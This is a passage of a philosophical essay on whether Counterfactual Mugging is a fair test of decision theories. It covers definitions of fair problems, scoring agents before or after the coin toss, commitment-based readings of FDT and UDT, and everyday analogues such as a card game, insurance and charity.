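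By late 2014, Slepnev had expressed a similar agent without the oracle, using provability logic, a formal language for statements about what arithmetic can prove. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, the agent is a formula that is true exactly when arithmetic proves that its truth would bring about the desired outcome. *From halting oracles to modal logic* is a tutorial on translating the programs into such formulas.

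The logic allows a clean definition of fairness. A problem is *extensional* if any two agents who take the same act get the same outcome. But a contributor who adopted this definition showed, with a proof of the 2012 argument, that it admits rigged problems too. For any theory that can be written in the logic, some provably extensional problem gives the second-best outcome to anyone who acts as the theory would, and the best outcome to anyone who acts differently.

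*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that a version of UDT written in this logic does at least as well as any given rival on any provably extensional problem, if its proof system is strong enough to establish what the rival would choose and get. One participant in the discussion concluded that an agent who beats UDT in a rigged problem does so by knowing something the UDT agent doesn't, not by being wiser. The UDT agent could do equally well if someone told her what her rival was going to do.

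Even this guarantee holds only when the problem *runs* the agent, so that the payoff depends on what she does. It fails when the problem contains a predictor who tries to prove what she will do. Suppose one universe rewards the agent if arithmetic can prove that she takes some act, and another rewards her if arithmetic can prove that she doesn't. It is easy to write a theory that wins in one of these universes, but no theory in the logic wins in both. A theory that did would have to act differently in the two universes, and arithmetic would have to prove that it does. But if arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and an agent who bases her choices on proofs would then act the same way in both. Arithmetic can't rule this out because it can't prove its own consistency.

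This matters for the mugging because Nesov doesn't specify how Omega makes its predictions. If Omega runs the agent's algorithm, as in Dai's program, then the payoffs depend only on the agent's behaviour. But if Omega rewards only people whom it can prove would pay, an agent might be willing to pay on tails when no proof of this exists. She would lose $100 on tails and get nothing on heads, even though she behaves exactly like someone whom Omega can prove would pay.

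### Cases that a definition should sort correctly

Another forum contributor, who had looked for an exact definition without finding one, listed some cases that it would have to get right:

- Newcomb's problem is fair, whether the predictor is perfect or makes random errors 1 per cent of the time.
- A predictor is unfair if it fills box B for people who consciously endorse taking one box, regardless of what they will actually do. Somebody might endorse one-boxing and then misunderstand the instructions.
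- A prisoner's dilemma is fair if each player responds to what the other would do in it and in *other fair problems*.
- A prisoner's dilemma is unfair if a player responds to what the other would do in an unfair problem.

PrudentBot, a program from earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma, shows why the list allows players to consider other problems. It cooperates with a partner only if it can prove that the partner would cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second check is sensible because it lets PrudentBot exploit programs that cooperate with everybody. By contrast, suppose BlueEyedBot will consider cooperating only with blue-eyed partners, and MetaBlueEyedBot will consider cooperating only with partners that cooperate with BlueEyedBot. MetaBlueEyedBot then discriminates by eye colour without ever checking anyone's eyes.

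The contributor's tentative definition is recursive. A fair environment turns the players' acts into payoffs and uses no other information about the players. A fair agent bases her choices only on what she expects to happen when fair agents meet in fair environments. A fair problem places one designated player in a fair environment where all the other agents are fair. The definition needs a way to stop the recursion. The obvious way is to rank agents by complexity and let each reason only about simpler ones, but the contributor worried that this would exclude interesting cases. An agent could also cheat by building a prejudice about eye colour into her probabilities.

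Omega would probably pass this standard, since it responds to what the agent would do when it asks her for money. So would No-mega and the mind reader who rewards two-boxers. The mind reader passes because Newcomb's problem is fair, and a fair agent may respond to what people would do in it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the mind reader unfair, so the two standards disagree about whether a problem may reward behaviour in a different problem. Critics accuse Omega of doing roughly this when the coin lands heads.

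### When the agent can out-compute the predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor, a case usually credited to Gary Drescher, is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. She can run the predictor's calculation and learn whether box B is full before she chooses. If she treats the answer as settled, she will take both boxes. The predictor can't simulate her, but it may work out in general terms that an agent like this will take both boxes, and then it leaves B empty. The predictor can completely understand a much simpler agent who always takes one box, so that agent gets $1,000,000.

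A related game shows how the ability to predict another player can be a disadvantage. A person and a UDT agent who can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars as they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person reasons that the UDT agent will predict her number and choose the best response to it, so she writes 9. The UDT agent predicts this and writes 1.

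A LessWrong user asked in 2019 whether Agent Simulates Predictor is fair. The predictor responds only to the choice it expects, as in Newcomb's problem, but it accurately predicts only agents whose algorithms are simple enough. Two agents who make the same choice can therefore get different amounts because of how they reach it. Slepnev replied that the case didn't seem fair in spirit and didn't fit any of his three classes. He added that he had no definition of fairness for programs without oracles, which are the only kind anyone can build.

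According to another reply, the case looks fair if we imagine a long series of similar games where both sides know the results of all earlier games. The predictor can then use a logical inductor, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves with more results. The predictor will eventually learn how the agent behaves, however complicated her code is, so only her policy matters.

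This repair is attractive for Newcomb's problem, but it would ruin Counterfactual Mugging as a test, because a CDT agent also has reason to pay once the offer recurs. Defenders of the test must instead stipulate that Omega understands every agent equally well the first time.

Some people in the 2019 discussion doubted that it was worth defining fairness to exclude hard cases. One of them argued that if one theory does well in Agent Simulates Predictor and another does well elsewhere, a third theory could identify the kind of problem and apply whichever of the two suits it. The person who had asked the question suspected that doing well in hard cases means doing badly in others. Skalse's recipe partly supports that suspicion, because it also applies to the combined theory.

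### How much the mugging depends on a definition

Answering the charge that Counterfactual Mugging is unfair to CDT doesn't require an exact definition of fairness. In all the rigged problems above that defeat a particular theory, someone consults that theory, or an agent who follows it, no matter who is playing. In Counterfactual Mugging, Omega predicts the actual player. A rough rule could therefore allow payoffs to depend on the player's own behaviour but not on what a named theory recommends. This would exclude DP(XDT), the copy of Fiona and the 2012 cases, but keep Newcomb's problem and the mugging.

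The rule is too crude to be a general definition. It would exclude an ordinary prisoner's dilemma against somebody known to follow CDT. A problem-setter could also evade it by working out XDT's advice privately and describing the boxes' contents in another way that XDT's followers find hard to interpret.

An exact definition matters more for what defenders want to conclude from the mugging. Unless they can find a principled reason to exclude DP(XDT), the unbeaten theory that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for doesn't exist, and every theory loses to a rival in at least one fair problem. In that case, CDT's lower average winnings in the mugging are only weak evidence against it. They are still some evidence, because a theorist can avoid that loss by adopting UDT, whereas any theory she adopts to avoid the loss in DP(XDT) will face its own version of the problem.

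But a refuser who has seen tails denies that she has lost anything, and none of these definitions implies that she has. Paying is the best choice in the game tree only if we group her with the agent inside Omega's simulation, and in the program only if we average over a coin whose result she already knows.

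## Whether to score the agent before or after the coin lands

Whether a refuser has lost anything depends on whom we compare her with. Suppose Omega plays its game once with each of 1,000 people who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse, and predicts all of them correctly. If the coin tosses in each group split evenly, 500 people in each get heads and 500 get tails.

| People we compare | Payers' average | Refusers' average | Who does better |
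|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who played | $4,950 | $0 | payers, by $4,950 |
| Those who got heads | $10,000 | $0 | payers, by $10,000 |
| Those who got tails, whom Omega asked for money | −$100 | $0 | refusers, by $100 |

The payers take home $4,950,000 in total and the refusers take home nothing. But among the 1,000 people whom Omega asked for money, every refuser ends up $100 ahead of every payer. Both results are correct, but they describe different groups. We can't say which theory wins until we choose a group, and playing more rounds would not change that.

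Most people judge an ordinary gamble by its odds beforehand. Someone who stakes $100 on a fair coin toss to win $10,000 has made a good bet, even if she loses and ends up poorer than everyone who declined it. Defenders of paying want to judge agents who pay Omega in the same way. But Nesov's agent, unlike the gambler, already knows that she has lost when she chooses.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) claims that agents who choose whole policies outperform agents who condition on their observations whenever the two methods disagree. The argument is that an agent who chooses policies can always pick the one a conditioning agent would have followed, though the reverse isn't always possible. The best policy must therefore be at least as good as whatever the conditioning agent does.

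This is correct if "good" means good on average by the probabilities held before the observation, as in the top row of the table. In the bottom row, the agent who chooses policies was also free to refuse, but she paid and is $100 behind. Anyone who uses the word "outperform" here already assumes that we score agents before the toss.

### Thinking about the case in advance

In 2019, Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, argued that nobody had properly justified this assumption. He leaned towards paying, but pointed out that someone who refuses to pay doesn't deny that she would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. She thinks this is irrelevant now, so repeating it won't change her mind.

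Yudkowsky had said that rational agents should win, and that no one has to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem just because a theory of rationality tells her to, since she can simply take one. Leong also used this argument against paying in counterfactual mugging, replying that an agent who has seen tails can simply keep her $100.

Demski answered that the relevant kind of winning is the kind we can assess when choosing how to make decisions. At that point we don't know which way any coin will land, and paying looks better. Leong wondered why a causal theorist couldn't defend two-boxing in the same way. Demski replied that, as far as he can tell now, causal decision theory does worse in Newcomb's problem.

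Another common defence of paying is that the agent would have committed to it if she had known about the game. Leong replied that she didn't know and didn't commit, so someone has to explain why she should act as if she had. He contrasted this with Newcomb's problem, where a person who acts as if she had committed to one box will usually find the million in it. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who acts after tails as if she had made no commitment is right about that, and she keeps her $100.

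A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* also argued that people can only precommit before the toss, so Omega rewards a precommitment but asks for a commitment. Omega also rewards people who never committed to anything, but the distinction matters because, even if a forewarned agent should bind herself to pay, it doesn't follow that an agent who isn't bound should pay too.

Demski tried to give a reason for scoring the agent before the coin lands. He sees decision theory as thinking that people do in advance to help them make decisions later. Anyone who reads about the mugging today can see that the coin might land either way and that paying is better on average, so they should count a recommendation to pay in a theory's favour. More generally, he counts it against a decision method if someone using it would commit to one action ahead of time and then prefer another when the time comes.

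This rule allows for ordinary changes of mind. Someone who plans to go to the grocery store may stay home when she hears that it is closed. This is consistent with the rule because she never planned to go *even if it was closed*. A CDT agent who thinks about the mugging beforehand, however, plans to pay if the coin lands tails. When it does, she refuses, although she has learned nothing that her plan didn't already cover.

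Leong accepted that this counts against CDT but didn't think it was conclusive. He said it might persuade someone to give up $100, but perhaps not to let herself be tortured. He also had no objection to committing now to pay in future muggings. He was puzzled by a mugging that has already happened to someone who had never considered it, which is the case Nesov described.

Demski thought it was a mistake to imagine agents who come from nowhere, face one problem and disappear. An agent has evolved or been built, and he saw no sharp line between that kind of preparation and thinking ahead. In his view, an agent with no history would have had no chance to learn how to reason, and any choice would be as reasonable as any other. Leong answered that an agent could learn about Omega from trustworthy witnesses without having prepared a response, and that a theory should tell her what to do then.

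By this stage, Demski had conceded that refusing a few muggings before learning to accept them isn't clearly irrational, and that the only clear mistake is to refuse forever. But Nesov's agent gets only one offer, so a refuser could agree with all of this and keep her money. Demski also warned that much of his argument fails for agents with limited computing power. He still thought paying was right, for roughly the reasons he had given.

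### Two charges of circularity

Leong thought that appeals to average winnings were circular. These appeals are meant to show that an agent should take the heads branch into account, but paying gives higher average winnings only because the average already includes that branch.

Demski replied that the same is true of the standard that favours refusing. If an EDT agent asks which way of deciding will bring her the most in each situation, given what she knows in it, she will conclude that she should follow EDT, because that is what EDT already measures. Any theory could pass a test of this kind. But if she asks which way of deciding has the highest expected value *by her present estimate*, she will arrive at an updateless theory instead.

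He added that his own argument begins with the fact that people thinking about the mugging don't yet know how any coin will land, not with the average. Leong called this an attempt to prove the point by definition, since we can just as easily imagine a mugging that is already under way. Leong admitted that he had no argument from first principles for considering only the branch that happened, but he treated it as the default because most people would probably start there.

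But I would be hasty to call this exchange a draw if that meant the two positions were equally well supported for everyone.

Demski's argument works well for readers of the problem, who are in the position he describes and have good reason to prefer paying in muggings they might face later, but Nesov's agent has never been in that position.

They also disagreed about whether she should care what happens to a self who doesn't exist. Leong asked why anyone should value money that goes to such a self, and thought we could at least imagine an agent who places no value on it. He then supposed that she must lose a hand because Omega would have saved her life if the coin had landed heads. Demski compared this to giving up a hand to save someone who would have taken a similar risk for her. He thought this was a good trade, even though the situation in which she would have benefited never came about.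 Leong replied that this wouldn't persuade an agent who is selfish towards her counterfactual selves.

An agent who can't decide between these views might pay as a hedge. Leong mentioned that even a one-in-fifty chance of being wrong to refuse would justify paying, which is almost exactly the break-even point. If paying is worth $4,950 on one view and −$100 on the other, paying is the better bet when the first view's probability is above 100/5,050, or about 1.98 per cent. Leong thought this was sensible advice for someone who actually meets Omega, but that it doesn't help determine which view is correct. The calculation also treats the two amounts as comparable, although one is an average over both branches and the other is a loss in one of them.

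### Agents who would rewrite themselves

Some agents could not only make promises but also change how they make decisions. If such an agent expects to meet predictors like Omega, then even according to CDT, she should become someone who pays. Demski concluded that highly capable agents would end up paying, whatever theory they started with. He thought this made updateless theories worth studying and imitating, whether or not some other theory is the right one.

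The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cautions that a good reason to become a certain kind of agent needn't be evidence that such agents are right. If Omega offered someone millions for believing that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring the belief might be worth it, but the belief would still be false. He allows that the argument from self-modification might survive if it were restricted to fair cases, or to changes that are useful in a wide range of situations. Paying Omega doesn't require a false belief, so the mugging is a better case for self-modification than the Paris example. But a theorist who restricts the argument to fair cases can't also use it to show that the mugging is fair.

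Yudkowsky, commenting on an essay by Elias Schmied, says that a CDT agent who could modify herself would become "Son-of-CDT", which differs from an FDT agent and loses to agents who committed themselves earlier. This is because the timing of Omega's scan matters, as it does for a CDT agent's commitments. She will make herself pay if the scan is still to come, but leave herself free to refuse if it has already happened.

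Schmied replies that hardly anyone needs to worry about this, because nobody has been predicting people in enough detail before they make such a commitment. That seems true of ordinary life, but in Nesov's case Omega can predict the agent well enough, and Nesov doesn't say when it gathered its information. The argument from self-modification therefore supports paying only in some versions of the case. Even in those versions, it shows what the agent would have done with an opportunity she never had.

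Philosophers have studied a similar question about people who do make plans. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Chrisoula Andreou examines arguments that a rational agent can carry out a plan that conflicts with her present preferences. According to some of these arguments, it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. According to others, it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating, even when it leads to a choice she would rather not make. Nesov's agent has no plan to reconsider, so only the arguments about ways of deliberating could apply to it.

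### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Leong eventually accepted updateless reasoning because of a different game, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, which he and Slepnev invented independently. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin, announces the result and asks the agent for $100 either way. It then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

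| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

People who always pay are $9,900 better off than people who always refuse, and it no longer matters whether we score them before or after the toss. Slepnev said he couldn't think of a case in which an agent who ignored her counterfactual selves was certain to get more.

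The game consists of two muggings, one for each side of the coin, so paying on only one side is worth $4,950, the usual value of paying in a single mugging. It is a prisoner's dilemma because refusing always saves $100 if we hold fixed what the agent would have done after the other result. Refusing gets her $10,000 instead of $9,900 if she would have paid, and $0 instead of −$100 if she would have refused. An agent who reasons like this will refuse on both sides and get nothing.

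But she may not be entitled to hold the other choice fixed. When Slepnev suggested the game, a commenter objected that her choices on heads and tails are so closely correlated that even EDT would recommend paying. Someone answered that the two choices follow different observations and needn't match. Another critic compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma between twins in a green room and a blue room, where the colours distinguish the twins but don't influence what either decides.

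Whether an EDT agent should pay depends on how strongly her choices after the two results are correlated. Let *c* be the probability that she would do the same thing after either result. She expects *c* × $10,000 − $100 if she pays and (1 − *c*) × $10,000 if she refuses. She should therefore pay whenever *c* is greater than 0.505, and most people are surely more consistent than that.

An EDT agent can pay in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma and refuse in the original mugging without being inconsistent, which weakens the connection between the two games. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, paying is evidence that she is about to receive $10,000. In the mugging, nobody receives anything after tails, so even a perfect correlation would give her no reason to pay.

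Leong agreed that the objection was good and proposed that Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. Someone who would pay the smaller amount might then refuse to pay the larger one, so she would have to consider her whole policy. The change seems too small, because with $10,000 at stake, a person who would pay $100 would almost certainly pay $200 for the same reasons.

He later replaced the payments with a button in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. An agent who doesn't care about the other branch has a reason to press it, but she would press it whichever way the coin landed, and this leaves her worse off in both cases. As before, an EDT agent could presumably leave the button alone for her own sake, if pressing it is a sign that she would also have pressed it in the other branch.

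One critic of the original dilemma distinguished two meanings of "considering the other branch". An agent might recognise that what she would have done there affects what she gets here, or she might give up money here so that her counterpart there gets more. The dilemma shows that it is a mistake to ignore the other branch in the first sense. It gives her no reason to consider it in the second sense, which is what paying Omega in the mugging requires.

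### Which earlier moment to choose

To score the agent before the toss, we also have to decide how long before. With a coin, the choice may seem obvious because everyone gives heads a probability of one half until the coin lands. The choice is harder if the game depends on a mathematical fact.

Carlsmith describes a version that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Omega picks a digit without knowing whether it is odd or even. If the digit is odd, Omega will ask the agent for $1,000. If it is even, Omega will give her $1,000,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid the $1,000 had the digit been odd. The digit is odd, and Omega asks for the money.

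If the agent starts out believing that odd and even are equally likely, paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. If she has already calculated the digit at the start, paying is worth −$1,000. For starting beliefs between these, paying is the better policy unless she is more than about 99.9 per cent sure that the digit is odd. Yet the digit was odd all along, and she could have worked this out at any time without observing anything.

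Demski thought it sensible to refuse a mugging based on the first digit of pi, which everyone knows is 3. For the fifth digit, he thought an agent might reasonably pay or refuse, depending on her prior. He also imagined an updateless agent who knows from the start that she is in the branch where Omega asks for money. She would refuse, but only a builder who also knew the result and didn't care about the other branch would want to make her that way. Which muggings an agent accepts therefore depends partly on what she or her builder knew at the start.

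Carlsmith finds it very unclear which state of belief an agent should evaluate policies from, and which policy would be best from any given state. A defender of paying can't justify choosing the moment just before the toss on the grounds that it favors paying, since a refuser could choose the moment just after because it favors refusing. Choosing the earliest possible moment doesn't solve the problem either. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) points out that a CDT agent could adopt a point of view from before her birth and imagine choosing her genes. If those genes determine whether she takes one box or two, the value of each policy depends on the moment from which she evaluates it.

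Scoring the agent from before the coin lands also requires a prior that includes the game. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), UDT makes sense only if an agent's earlier self can foresee every situation she might face. Nesov's agent did not foresee Omega, so someone has to construct that prior for her.

Swapping the coin for a digit of pi also removes one possible reason for paying. Modal realists think that other ways the world could have been are as real as this one. A modal realist who pays after tails can think of another person, just like her, who really does collect the $10,000. But a digit of pi that is odd in our world is odd in every possible world. In a comment under *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Wei Dai says that ignoring one's observations fits well with modal realism, but that it is unclear what view of reality would make sense of ignoring a mathematical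 fact. Carlsmith notes that using a digit may not exclude other worlds completely, since Omega could perhaps have picked a different digit.

### Reading the theories as advice about commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), Schmied proposed a way around the dispute. He suggests that defenders of FDT and UDT have really been studying which commitments an agent should make. He asks readers to make a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it will pay Omega after tails but can still agree with causal theorists that the payment itself is irrational.

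Under this reading, scoring the agent before the toss shows which commitments she should make, and scoring her after it shows which act is rational if she has made none. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran takes a similar view in a comment on the essay. He thinks CDT and FDT correctly answer different questions, and he compares them to act and rule utilitarianism, which judge single acts and general rules by their consequences.

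Dai didn't want to give up the word "rational" so easily. He wanted a theory on which people should always do what is rational, and he saw no reason to settle for advice about forcing one's future self to be irrational until someone had shown that no such theory exists. Schmied answered that the proposal is mainly a way to explain these ideas to sceptics, and that he doesn't think it ultimately works. He also suggested that rationality might have two sides, one concerned with decisions and the other with commitments.

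A reader pointed out that a commitment made today would cover only what the person learns afterwards. It would require her to pay if Omega tosses a coin next week, but it gives her no reason to ignore facts she already knows. This makes it more cautious than UDT, and it would block many possible muggings. It also gives Nesov's original agent no reason to pay, because she had made no such commitment when Omega arrived.

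Schmied's commitment is deliberately vague. He tells worried readers that if it turns out to require something crazy, they can decide they never meant that. This makes it safer to adopt but less binding, since an agent who has just seen tails could say the same about handing over $100. Another reader set a limit, saying he would give up a few hundred dollars because his past self would have wanted him to, but would not burn to death for that reason.

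## Whether the case resembles choices people face

Counterfactual mugging involves Omega, a predictor that nobody has met or expects to meet. In the 2019 discussion of Agent Simulates Predictor, Wei Dai proposed that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. He thought Newcomb's problem qualifies because it distils the prisoner's dilemma, which captures something about how people cooperate. He thought Agent Simulates Predictor also qualifies, because it captures something about bargaining.

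Leong, who had started the discussion, replied that the real world can be unfair, so a realistic problem isn't automatically a fair one. Another participant, closer to Dai's view, said that people do meet agents who demand the impossible, such as toddlers.

Leong asks whether a problem is even-handed, meaning that it treats people alike if they behave alike. Dai asks whether it is representative, meaning that doing well in it is a sign of doing well in choices people actually face. A problem can be one without the other. For example, someone in hospital may be pleased by a visitor who came out of affection and hurt by one who came out of duty. This situation is realistic, but it isn't even-handed, because the patient may respond differently to two visitors who behave alike.

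Omega is even-handed in this sense, but the mugging is representative only if ordinary life contains choices with the same structure. In such choices, a person gives something up in one branch and gains in another because somebody correctly judged what she would do.

### A card game for two people

The best candidate is a card game that Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe in *Embedded Agency*. Alice receives a random card, either high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is high.

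Bob does best by honestly reporting how likely he thinks it is that Alice's card is high. If he thinks the probability is *q* and reports *p*, his expected loss is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Alice wants him to think her card is low.

Alice will play only once and sees that her card is low. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice. If she shows low cards as a rule, he will know that a hidden card is high, so she would have lost $1 with a high card. If she never shows her card, he says ½ and she loses 25¢ whichever card she has. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50¢ on average, twice as much as never showing any.

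Demski and Garrabrant call this game equivalent to Counterfactual Mugging. Hiding a low card corresponds to paying Omega:

| | Counterfactual Mugging | Card game |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent makes the sacrifice | tails | low card |
| What it costs her | $100 | 25¢ |
| When the policy benefits her | heads | high card |
| What she gains then | $10,000 | 75¢ |
| Average advantage of the policy | $4,950 | 25¢ |

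CDT and EDT agents who see a low card will show it, because they know the high card is no longer possible, while a UDT agent will keep it hidden.

The card game avoids some of the doubts about Nesov's case. Bob doesn't make a suspicious offer or ask for money, and he has an ordinary reason to care what Alice would do. If Alice learns the rules before she sees her card, she also starts with the beliefs that make hiding it look like a good policy, so nobody has to construct those beliefs for her, as they do for Nesov's agent.

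Bob needs to know something about Alice in particular, but he doesn't need superhuman powers. If he assumed that everyone shows low cards, hiding one would cost her $1. Suppose he judges whether she shows low cards or never shows any, is right with probability *a*, and never doubts his judgement. If she never shows her card, she loses 0.25*a* + (1 − *a*) dollars on average. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing on a low card, and on a high card she loses $1 if he judges her correctly and 25¢ if he doesn't, so her average loss is 0.5 × (*a* + 0.25(1 − *a*)) dollars. Never showing is the better policy when *a* is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent, which a close friend might manage.

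But a friend would probably learn this by watching how Alice behaves, so reputation matters again. If they play regularly, even a CDT agent has a reason to hide a low card. Suppose that showing one permanently convinces Bob that she shows low cards. She saves 25¢ today but loses an extra 25¢ on average in every later game, so she should hide the card if she expects at least two more games.

Most familiar reasons for secrecy involve repeated situations. A press office that denied every false rumour would confirm the true ones by staying silent, so it refuses to comment on any of them, but it also expects more questions next week. Demski and Garrabrant exclude repetition by having Alice play only once. Their game shows that the mugging's structure doesn't depend on a godlike predictor, but not that people often face it without repetition.

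### Lottery tickets, insurance and charity

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed a more everyday example. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets for a prize of $10,000. It comes to your house with only two tickets left, one of which must be the winner, but you are out. Your neighbour buys one on your behalf, and it loses. Do you pay him back the $100?

Most people would probably pay the neighbour, and one commenter said they would because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But other commenters pointed out that you will go on living next door to him and will want similar favours from him. It is also unclear whether he would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him for a losing ticket. If he would have handed them over anyway, your willingness to repay him makes no difference to what you would have won. The neighbour also lost money trying to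 help you, whereas Omega has spent nothing, so a sense of fairness is enough to explain why people would repay him.

Insurance has odds similar to the mugging's. In another LessWrong thread from 2009, a commenter imagined an insurer asking for $1,000 because it would have paid $300,000 if it had found that the customer's house would burn down. The commenter argued that, as in the mugging, people can't be insured only in the cases where they need it. A homeowner can't wait until the house has burned down to pay a month's premium and still expect a payout.

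Insurance differs from the mugging because a homeowner pays her premium before she knows whether there will be a fire, so CDT recommends buying insurance whenever it is worth the price. She may not regret the premium after a year without a fire, but as another commenter replied, she wouldn't have bought the policy if she had known there would be no fire. Insurance would resemble the mugging only if the insurer sent its first bill at the end of a safe year, to people who had never heard of it, and explained that it would have compensated only those it expected to pay the bill, and few people would pay it.

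Friendship may come closer. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* observed that, although we don't meet Omegas, we like having friends who would give us $1,000 in a once-in-a-lifetime emergency because they believe we would do the same for them. Nobody wants to call such friends irrational. The reply was that the friend who gives the money might need help herself one day, so she is considering a real possibility in her future. Without that possibility, the case is more like the mugging but less like ordinary friendship, and she may still give the money because she cares about her friend.

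People can give to charity without expecting anything in return. *"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"* (2018) quotes a passage in which the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a poor woman approaching a rich man. She tells him that before God decided which of them would be rich, she resolved that if she were the rich one, she would give to him if and only if she predicted that he would give to her in the opposite situation. Alexander thinks people who pay in the mugging might agree to this too, and that this reasoning leads most of the way to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of society before learning their place in it.

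He admits that this glosses over whether the poor person can predict the rich one, and whether she made her resolution before she knew she was poor. Real beggars have done neither, so a rich man's refusal to give doesn't imply that he would have received less had he been poor. He loses nothing in any branch by refusing.

Alexander had explained the weakness of the veil in *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (Alexander 2014). No such veil exists, and a king who knows he is a king has no selfish reason to stop oppressing people, even if a god enforces every agreement. Alexander imagines a hundred men, numbered by strength, who meet in pairs, with the stronger man able to rob the weaker. Someone proposes a ban on robbery that would bind only those who sign it. The strongest men won't sign because they gain from robbery. Mr 50 might have signed in return for protection from them, but without their signatures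 he would give up robbing others and get nothing back. Mr 49 then has the same reason to refuse, and so on down to Mr 2. An updateless agent could avoid this by choosing as if she didn't know her own number, but the king declines to ignore his position in this way.

His short story *Being John Rawls* adds the missing predictor. A foundation gives poor applicants a drug that makes them dream a whole life as someone rich, and helps only those who are generous in the dream. When the foundation asks a banker for a donation, he answers that these people would have helped him but never did, so he owes them nothing. The foundation's head compares them to a would-be murderer whose gun jams, since we judge him as harshly as one who succeeds. That is a reasonable point about character, but the banker could accept it and still keep his money, just as someone can admire the disposition to pay Omega and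 still refuse to pay.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

If a human is to play Omega's part, the case has to work with an unreliable predictor. It does, since paying is the better policy whenever the predictor is right about payers and refusers alike more than 50.5 per cent of the time. The advantage of paying grows quickly above that figure:

| Accuracy | Expected value of paying | Expected value of refusing |
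|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,450 | $2,500 |
| 50.5% | $2,475 | $2,475 |
| 60% | $2,950 | $2,000 |
| 90% | $4,450 | $500 |

If payers and refusers are not equally easy to predict, paying is the better policy when the predictor expects payers to pay more than one percentage point more often than it expects refusers to. A predictor that expects everyone to pay is always right about payers, but it gives nobody a reason to become one because it rewards refusers just as often.

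A perceptive friend could easily meet this requirement. One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* planned to play Omega with friends for small sums and guessed that 59 per cent of them would pay, but never tried it.

Another commenter there got the same 50.5 per cent for a version of Newcomb's problem with a similar ratio of prizes. In that problem, an EDT agent takes one box once the predictor is accurate enough. In the mugging, greater accuracy makes paying a better policy, but it never gives an EDT agent who is sure the coin landed tails a reason to pay. A human predictor therefore makes the case more realistic but doesn't settle the dispute over when to score the agent.

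A third commenter considered Omega's honesty as well as its accuracy, and calculated that paying is worthwhile if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that Omega is both right and trustworthy, since 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 equals the $50 that paying costs on average. This figure is lower than 50.5 per cent because the commenter assumed that refusers never get anything. That is sensible if Omega is a con man, who pays nobody, but an honest predictor who makes mistakes would sometimes pay refusers.

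A con man can promise any prize he likes. Raising the prize to $1,000,000 lowers the threshold from one per cent to one in ten thousand, but gives his victim no more reason to believe him. The commenter suspected that someone who wouldn't believe the first offer shouldn't be persuaded by the second, but wasn't sure how to express this mathematically.

### An agent who might be the simulation

The banker in Alexander's story also anticipates the argument that he should give because he can't prove he isn't a poor applicant dreaming that he is a banker. Nesov's agent is in a similar position if Omega simulates her whenever the coin lands heads. Paying brings the real person $10,000 if she is the simulation and costs $100 if she is not. If she cares about the real person's money, paying is therefore worthwhile when the chance that she is the simulation is above 100/10,100, or just under 1 per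 cent.

An agent who reasons like this pays for ordinary causal reasons, so the mugging no longer distinguishes CDT from UDT. To restore the contrast, a theorist has to stipulate that Omega predicts in some other way, or that the agent is certain she is real. The card game already avoids the problem, because a human Bob can reason about Alice without creating a simulated person who might think she is Alice.

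In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter showed that the simulation argument can also lead an agent to pay when paying is a bad policy. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails, pays only $100 on heads, and runs two simulations on heads instead of one. The policy of paying loses 50¢ per game on average, or $500 over a thousand games. But an agent who counts one real person and two simulations might give herself a two-thirds chance of being simulated. Paying then seems worth ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33.

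The person defending the argument accepted the problem and suggested a correction. The two simulations produce only one payment between them, so neither can take credit for the whole $100. If each gets credit for half, paying is worth ⅔ × $50 − ⅓ × $101, or about −33¢, and she refuses. The correction works however many simulations Omega runs, because the total credit always equals one prize.

But a causal theorist may find this hard to accept. If Omega pays only when both simulations pay, and one of them will, then the other's choice determines whether the real person gets the full $100. An agent who reasons this way will pay $101 when an updateless agent would refuse. The two theories still disagree in this version, but CDT now recommends paying.

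The same commenter proposed a stranger case, in which Omega predicts the agent's choice without simulating her. If the coin lands heads, her penniless friend Bill creates a simulation of her and makes it think Omega is asking for $100. Nothing the simulation does affects the prize. The defender of the simulation argument said that Bill's simulation gave him no reason to pay, and a causal theorist would agree.

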